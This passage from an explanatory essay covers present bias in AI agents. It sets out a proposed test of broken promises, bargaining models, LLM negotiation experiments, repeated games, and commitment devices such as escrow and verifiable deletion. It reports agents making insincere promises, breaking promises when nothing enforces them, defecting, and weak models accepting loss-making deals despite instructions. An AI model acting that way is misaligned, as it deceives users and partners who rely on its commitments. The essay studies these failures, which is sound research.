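
A resolute agent's note would also have to record when the agent made the promise or how it valued the options at the time. Otherwise, the new run may read and understand the promise but still prefer to break it.

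### An experiment that would isolate reversals

A test of reversals needs a promise, a delay and a temptation, and no existing experiment has all three. In the July games, the models made their own promises, but there was no delay between the rewards. The chat channel had a delay but no temptation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the marshmallow test described earlier, so its agents face a temptation at every step but make no promise.

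A better test could use the 16-or-30 choice. An agent working on a long task learns that at a later step it can take 16 extra searches immediately or get 30 one step after that. The researchers would then proceed as follows:

1. They ask a separate copy of the agent, in private, which option it plans to take. This detects insincere promises without influencing the agent that makes the promise.
2. They let the agent decide what to promise the user, including nothing at all, and give it no reward for promising.
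3. They vary only the number of steps until the choice. The payoffs, the gap between them and the amount of text in between stay the same.
4. When the choice arrives, they show the agent its promise and the two options again in the original words, and tell it nothing new.
5. They confirm in advance that the agent's tools can deliver either option.

The second step excludes the hitchhiker's problem. If the agent had already received something for its promise before the choice, it could break the promise even with stable preferences. The extra searches must also be equally useful whenever they arrive, or the agent might have a practical reason to want them sooner.

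An agent might have to choose between a reward of 16 and a reward of 30 that arrives one step later. If it discounted exponentially, it would prefer the same reward however far away the choice was, so it would keep any sincere promise about it. If it discounted by 1/(1+t), it would sincerely promise to wait for the 30 when the choice was at least one step away, but would take the 16 when the time came to choose. If it had to promise and choose at the same step, it would promise to take the 16 and do so.

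The researchers would also need to know how often the agent changes its mind for no reason. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model, gpt-oss-20b, at many points while it reasoned about its next move in a simple grid, and made it choose at once. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, usually about halfway through its reasoning, even though the grid stayed the same. A single broken promise could easily be such a switch.

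One way to measure this is to ask some agents to reconsider while the choice is still far away. Random changes should be about as common then as at the moment of choice, whereas reversals caused by present bias should appear mainly when the 16 becomes available.

Researchers should run the test both within one conversation and across two sessions linked only by a note, which would show whether agents keep inherited promises less often than their own. Some agents should make no promise, to show whether promising changes the choice. Researchers should also record every refusal to promise, because a sophisticated agent would foresee taking the 16 and might decline to promise anything else. A count of broken promises would miss that agent's reversal, but asking it privately which option it wants its later self to take could reveal the conflict.

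## How does present bias affect bargaining and cooperation?

An agent can get poor results with other agents even if it never breaks a promise. When two agents bargain, the one more eager to settle today tends to accept less. When they deal with each other many times, each has a reason to cooperate only if it cares enough about later rounds. Present bias weakens an agent in both situations, but by very different amounts.

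### The alternating-offers game

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple model of bargaining in which two players divide a sum of 1. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or refuses. After a refusal they wait one round, and then the second player makes a proposal. They take turns until someone accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds, but waiting makes the sum less valuable to both. The first player gives weight d1 to a reward one round away, and the second gives it weight d2.

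Suppose that each player makes the same proposal whenever its turn comes, and that the other accepts it. Let x be the share the first player keeps when it proposes, and y the share the second player keeps when it proposes. The second player could refuse and get y a round later, which is worth d2 × y to it now, so the first player has to offer exactly that much:

1 − x = d2 × y.

By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1 × x. Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = d2 × (1 − d1 × x), and so

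x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

Two agents with no present bias and a discount factor of δ = 0.95 split the sum about 51 to 49. The proposer gets slightly more because a responder who refuses must wait another round. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this advantage disappears as both agents become fully patient, but that training cannot otherwise remove it.

Suppose one player has quasi-hyperbolic preferences and is sophisticated, so it knows that it will be just as biased in every later round. If it refuses an offer, it expects agreement in the next round, so it compares only a share now, with a weight of 1, and a share one round later, with a weight of βδ. It makes the same comparison in every later round, because each round becomes the present when it arrives. *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games* (Akin, 2005) therefore treats such a player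 as an ordinary one with a discount factor of βδ.

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, this factor is 0.665. The table shows the four possible pairings.

| Proposer | Responder | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 51% | 49% |
| Unbiased | Biased | 91% | 9% |
| Biased | Unbiased | 14% | 86% |
| Biased | Biased | 60% | 40% |

The biased responder gets so little because its bias counts against it twice. If it refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round, but an unbiased opponent will then accept no less than 86%. That leaves the biased agent 14% a round from now, which is worth only 9% to it today.

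An exponential agent with γ = 0.665 would get the same shares. The biased agent loses because it is impatient over a single step. Its preferences do not reverse during the bargaining, so its loss differs from the fees that a trader can extract from an agent whose preferences do reverse.

### When bargaining can end late

The calculation assumed that players ignore the history of the negotiation. In principle they could reward or punish each other for earlier offers, which might produce other equilibria. In *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018) proves that the equilibrium is unique and agreement is immediate if both players have a weak form of present bias. This means that each player discounts for one step of delay at least as heavily when the delay starts now as when it starts later. Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting all meet this condition.

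Some preferences that violate the condition lead to several equilibria, including some with delay. The same economist's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent* (Kodritsch, 2013), illustrates this with two players called Od and Eve. Suppose that Od discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.95. Eve gives a share now a weight of 1, a share in the next round a weight of 0.8, and anything later a weight of 0, so she has a moving horizon of two rounds. If Eve proposes first, one equilibrium is for her to keep about 21% immediately. In another, the bargaining goes like this:

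1. Eve demands everything, and Od refuses.
2. Od offers Eve 10%, and she accepts.

At the start, 10% in the next round is worth 8% to Eve. She cannot do better by making a reasonable offer straight away. If she did, Od would expect to get the whole sum a round later, so he would refuse anything below 95%, leaving her at most 5%. He could expect the whole sum because, if Eve refused his offer in that round, they would return to step 1 and the next agreement would be two rounds away, where it is worth nothing to her. Od doesn't offer less than 10% in step 2, because Eve would refuse and they would switch to the first equilibrium, which is worse for him.

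Here the inconsistency itself causes the harm. Od's threat works only because Eve is willing to wait one round when she proposes, but treats an agreement two rounds away as worthless when she responds. Kodritsch notes that several experiments have found roughly this pattern of preferences in people over short periods, but thinks it is too early to rely on those findings.

Present bias can also cause delay when the costs and benefits of an agreement arrive at different times. In Rubinstein's game, accepting brings an immediate reward. Suppose instead that signing an agreement takes effort worth 6 immediately and brings a benefit worth 10 one round later. For an agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, signing now is worth −6 + 6.65 = 0.65, while signing in the next round is worth 0.665 × (−6 + 9.5) = 2.33. A naive agent therefore puts off signing every time. An unbiased agent signs immediately, because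 signing now is worth 3.5 and waiting a round is worth 3.3. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* (2023) shows that the effect of present bias depends on the relative timing of costs and rewards.

### Naive and resolute bargainers

A naive agent with β = 0.7 expects to be unbiased from the next round onwards. Akin considers the case where it also assumes that its opponent believes this. As the responder, it thinks that refusing an offer would make it the proposer in a negotiation between two unbiased agents, where it would get 51%. That is worth 0.665 × 0.513 = 0.341 to it now, so it refuses anything below 34%. An unbiased proposer knows that this forecast is wrong but still has to offer 34%, and keeps 66% instead of 91%.

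When the naive agent proposes, it offers 49% and expects the opponent to accept. The opponent refuses, because it can get 66% a round later. The table compares the biased agent's results against an unbiased opponent. It includes a resolute agent, which applies β only to the wait between the first and second rounds and discounts by δ after that.

| Type of biased agent | Share as responder | Share as proposer |
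|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 9% | 14% |
| Naive | 34% | 34%, one round late |
| Resolute | 34% | 51% |

The resolute agent does at least as well as the others because it will be patient in later rounds, as the naive agent wrongly expects to be. Its advantage depends on the opponent knowing that it will be patient.

Two naive agents never agree. Each proposer offers 34%. Each responder believes that if it refuses, it can get the other to accept 34% a round later and keep 66% for itself. That later 66% is worth 44% to it now, so it refuses, and the same happens in the next round. Akin finds that if naive agents can learn from refusals, they do not agree before a critical date. An opponent can gain by waiting for such an agent to lower its expectations.

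A naive agent benefits from its naivety only because it misjudges its opponent as well as itself. Akin also considers a naive agent that takes the opponent's real strategy as given, and that agent accepts 9%, as a sophisticated one does.

### Winning by being unable to concede

The naive responder gets 34% because it will refuse anything less and its opponent knows this. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of advantage famous in the 1950s, with examples of negotiators who deliberately limit their own options. In one, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and loses $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than not buying. If the seller can see this, the seller does best by accepting $16,000.

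The seller has to know about the bet and believe in it. A secret bet would make the buyer refuse higher prices without giving the seller any reason to lower them. A sophisticated present-biased agent has a strong motive to look for a similar commitment. If it could visibly bind itself to refuse anything under 45%, an unbiased proposer would offer it 45% at once. A private resolution would not be enough, because once an offer of 9% arrived, the agent would rather accept it than wait.

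The danger is that both sides do this. Suppose the seller can make a matching bet against accepting less than $19,000. The table shows what each side gains from the sale, assuming that without bets they would split the $5,000 surplus equally.

| | Seller stays flexible | Seller bets |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays flexible | Each gains $2,500 | Buyer $1,000, seller $4,000 |
| Buyer bets | Buyer $4,000, seller $1,000 | No sale |

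If they decide at the same time, neither can safely assume that the other will stay flexible. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each bets 60% of the time, so they fail to make a sale 36% of the time. Each gains $1,600 on average, less than if bets were impossible. The two naive agents that never agree are in the bottom-right corner of this table, although neither meant to commit itself.

### Patience in negotiations between AI agents

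Schelling also observed that a negotiator can send a delegate with instructions the delegate cannot change. Companies that use AI agents to negotiate can do this. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested how much the instructions matter by running 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the main experiment, the prompts gave each agent its own discount factor and the other's.

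| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The more patient side got more, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the agents stayed much closer to an equal split than the model predicts. Humans depart from the model too. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave people unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the results.

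Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the four factors in their analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation, so patience explained about 14% of the total. Much of the rest may come from differences between companies' models, which that analysis left out. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received an average share of 70% with Alibaba's models and 40% with OpenAI's.

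An agent's owner can give it a discount factor that differs from the owner's own. In theory, the owner gains by making the agent look more patient. When sellers had a real factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models did earn the most with a prompt that set it at 0.9. But when buyers had a real factor of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average with a prompt that made them less patient. Faster agreement may be part of the reason, since negotiations took 3.09 rounds on average when the buyer's factor was 0.7 and 3.39 when both sides had 0.9. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when both owners choose their agents' discount factors strategically, which is where Schelling's problem of double commitment could appear.

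These studies also did not hide either side's patience from the other. *GLEE* (2024), a set of economic games for language models, includes versions of Rubinstein's bargaining game with hidden discount factors, which researchers could use to study the effect of hiding it.

There is good evidence that patience itself improves people's bargaining results. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) let people bargain rapidly but randomly assigned how long each would wait for payment after a disagreement. They found that patience causes better results, and that the size of the advantage depended on whether immediate payment was possible, which does not fit exponential discounting. More patient buyers also paid lower prices in more than 25 million eBay negotiations discussed in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), although patient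 buyers may differ from others in other ways.

None of the experiments with language models tested present bias. Liang and Xu's prompts specified exponential discounting, so the results show how agents respond to a stated discount factor. A researcher could test present bias by comparing a buyer given the weights 1, βδ, βδ² with a buyer given the exponential discount factor βδ. A sophisticated buyer should get the same share in both cases, while a naive buyer should get more with the first set of weights.

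### Cooperation under the threat of defection

Bargaining divides a gain once, but agents that meet repeatedly can also punish each other for bad behaviour. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in every round. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Both cooperate until one defects, after which both defect for ever.

A defection gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). For an unbiased agent, the later losses are worth

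2 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ).

The agent cooperates if this is at least 2, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. A present-biased agent multiplies all the later losses by β, so it cooperates only if

β × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + β).

With β = 0.5, the threshold rises to 2/3. The threat is credible at any level of patience, because an agent whose opponent always defects does best by defecting too.

An agent between the two thresholds sincerely plans to cooperate but then defects. With δ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the agent plans to cooperate in any future round because β applies to both the gain from defecting and the losses that follow, so it cancels and leaves a gain of 2 against losses of 3. When the round arrives, β applies only to the losses, which shrink to 1.5, so the agent defects.

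The threshold also depends on how much an agent would lose by defecting. In an example from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a seller earns 3 in each round by supplying good products. It could earn 4 once by supplying a bad one, after which the buyer would never buy again. An unbiased seller stays honest if δ is at least 1/4. With β = 0.5, δ must be at least 0.4.

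Present bias does much less harm in the repeated game than in bargaining. The agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, which gets only 9% as a responder, values the later losses from defecting at 26.6 and the immediate gain at 2. Its β would have to fall to about 0.05 before it defected. β has a large effect in bargaining because the agent compares the present with only one later round. In the repeated game, the agent compares the present with all later rounds together, and if its δ is high, their total value is large even after it multiplies them by β.

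Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) prove a general version of this comparison in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*. Unbiased players with some smaller discount factor can achieve every equilibrium result that biased players can. The paper also shows that reducing the bias does not always enlarge the set of possible results. This complication does not affect the prisoner's dilemma, because the harshest punishment, mutual defection, is already an equilibrium of a single round.

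Cooperation also fails if both agents know which round is the last. Neither has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This result doesn't depend on discounting, and it occurs even though the agents' preferences are consistent over time.

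An agent with a one-step horizon defects even if the game never ends, because it gives later rounds no weight. Hiding which round is last can restore cooperation between patient agents, but it makes no difference to a one-step agent.

A longer moving horizon can support cooperation. In an endless game, an agent that always looks three rounds ahead, counting the present one, compares 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for cooperating with 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 for defecting. It therefore cooperates, and it makes the same comparison in the next round. Two agents that care only about rewards up to a fixed date would defect from the start if both knew the date. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, only the agents with the fixed date are time-consistent, so in this case time inconsistency helps agents cooperate.

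Language models differ in how much the future affects their cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decided whether to help others at a cost to themselves, with a stated discount factor of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Most models cooperated more when the factor was higher, especially those that reason before answering. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. At 75%, further rounds are too unlikely to sustain cooperation with the payoffs above, yet OpenAI's model always cooperated, while Gemini always defected. *CoopEval* (2026) found that the probability of another round made no difference to how well repetition supported cooperation. An agent that ignores this probability may be following a habit from its training text, so its cooperation is weak evidence that it values the future.

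### What can bind agents to one another

Agents that don't expect to meet again, or don't care enough about future meetings, need some other way to make their promises believable. As the previous section described, language models often don't do what they said they would when nothing enforces it. Four devices could help, and each addresses different causes of broken promises.

In **escrow**, an agent gives money to a third party, which returns it only if the agent does what it promised. This works against insincerity, preference reversals, and the ordinary temptation to take a benefit and give nothing in return. The deposit, as the agent values it at the moment of choice, has to outweigh the temptation. Suppose that the agent in the 16-or-30 choice has promised to wait for the 30. If it gets its deposit back on Tuesday, anything above 1 is enough, as with the fine in the earlier section on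 self-binding. If the deposit comes back on Wednesday, the agent gives it half weight, so it has to be above 2. If it comes back ten days after Tuesday, it has to be above 11. Quick repayment therefore makes escrow more effective for a present-biased agent without requiring a larger deposit.

Escrow still requires a way to decide whether the agent kept its promise. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions hold, can decide this automatically, but only from facts that reach it in digital form. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of an agreement about how a building looks, which a smart contract cannot check without a reliable source. Escrow also does little to help an agent keep a promise that it has forgotten or never had the means to keep, so the partner may receive the deposit but not the work.

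**Legal contracts.** AI agents are not legal entities, so a contract has to bind the person or company behind the agent. This requires a link between the two, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares to a car's licence plate, since the plate connects the car to someone who can answer for it. Such a contract addresses insincerity and the problem of Parfit's traveller, who would rather not pay once rescued. However, Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that contracts cannot cover every situation and are expensive to enforce.

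Contracts are weaker against preference reversals because damages arrive late. An agent that discounts by 1/(1+t), with t in days, weights a penalty due in 364 days at 1/365, so the penalty would have to exceed 365 to outweigh a temptation worth 1 today. An agent that cares only about the current episode would ignore a penalty due after it ends, and its owner would have to pay.

In *CoopEval*'s simulated games, contracts often produced cooperation. Agents proposed contracts and voted on them, and one well-designed proposal was often enough. With a few exceptions, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that agents can find good terms, but the simulation leaves out the cost and delay of going to court.

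Binding agreements also make mistakes harder to undo. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such deals. The strongest models never accepted one. An owner who lets a weak agent sign enforceable contracts therefore needs a separate check on its arithmetic.

**Programs that read each other's code.** The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that players could submit programs that read one another before acting. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 3. If only one does, the other faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player needs patience, so the method could work even for agents with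 a one-step horizon.

Letting players read each other's programs is the most direct answer to insincerity, because the other side can see what the agent will do. Parfit's driver could see whether the traveller will pay, and a partner could detect a coming preference reversal before relying on the agent. But Schlegel and Sun note that the method has problems when players cannot inspect the whole program, or when its owner can change it afterwards. It is hard to apply to language models because nobody can yet predict all of a model's behaviour by reading its weights. Requiring programs to match exactly is also fragile, since two agents that both want to cooperate will defect if their code differs in one irrelevant line.

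Openness has a cost in bargaining too. An opponent that can read an agent's discount function knows exactly how little it will accept.

**Verifiable deletion.** An agent sometimes promises not to use something. Suppose a seller has information worth 10 to a buyer and asks 6 for it. The buyer wants to inspect it first, but would then have no reason to pay. The seller foresees this and shows nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, and Schlegel and Sun propose a solution for AI agents. The buyer sends an agent to inspect the information inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that lets outsiders verify which program it is running. If the agent decides not to buy, the program deletes what the agent saw, so the buyer can get the net gain of 4 only by paying.

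Deleting information removes an agent's temptation to exploit it after a deal fails. Even an agent with stable preferences faces this temptation. Schlegel and Sun argue that deletion could also speed up bargaining. Negotiators sometimes refuse good offers to build a reputation for toughness, and an agent that verifiably forgets earlier offers cannot use them to maintain that reputation.

The protection depends on the security of the hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring memory access and timing, and deleting data inside the chip does not remove copies that have already left it. The device also enforces only the promise to forget, not a promise to deliver or pay. Forgetting also conflicts with the repeated game, where an agent has to remember a defection to punish it.
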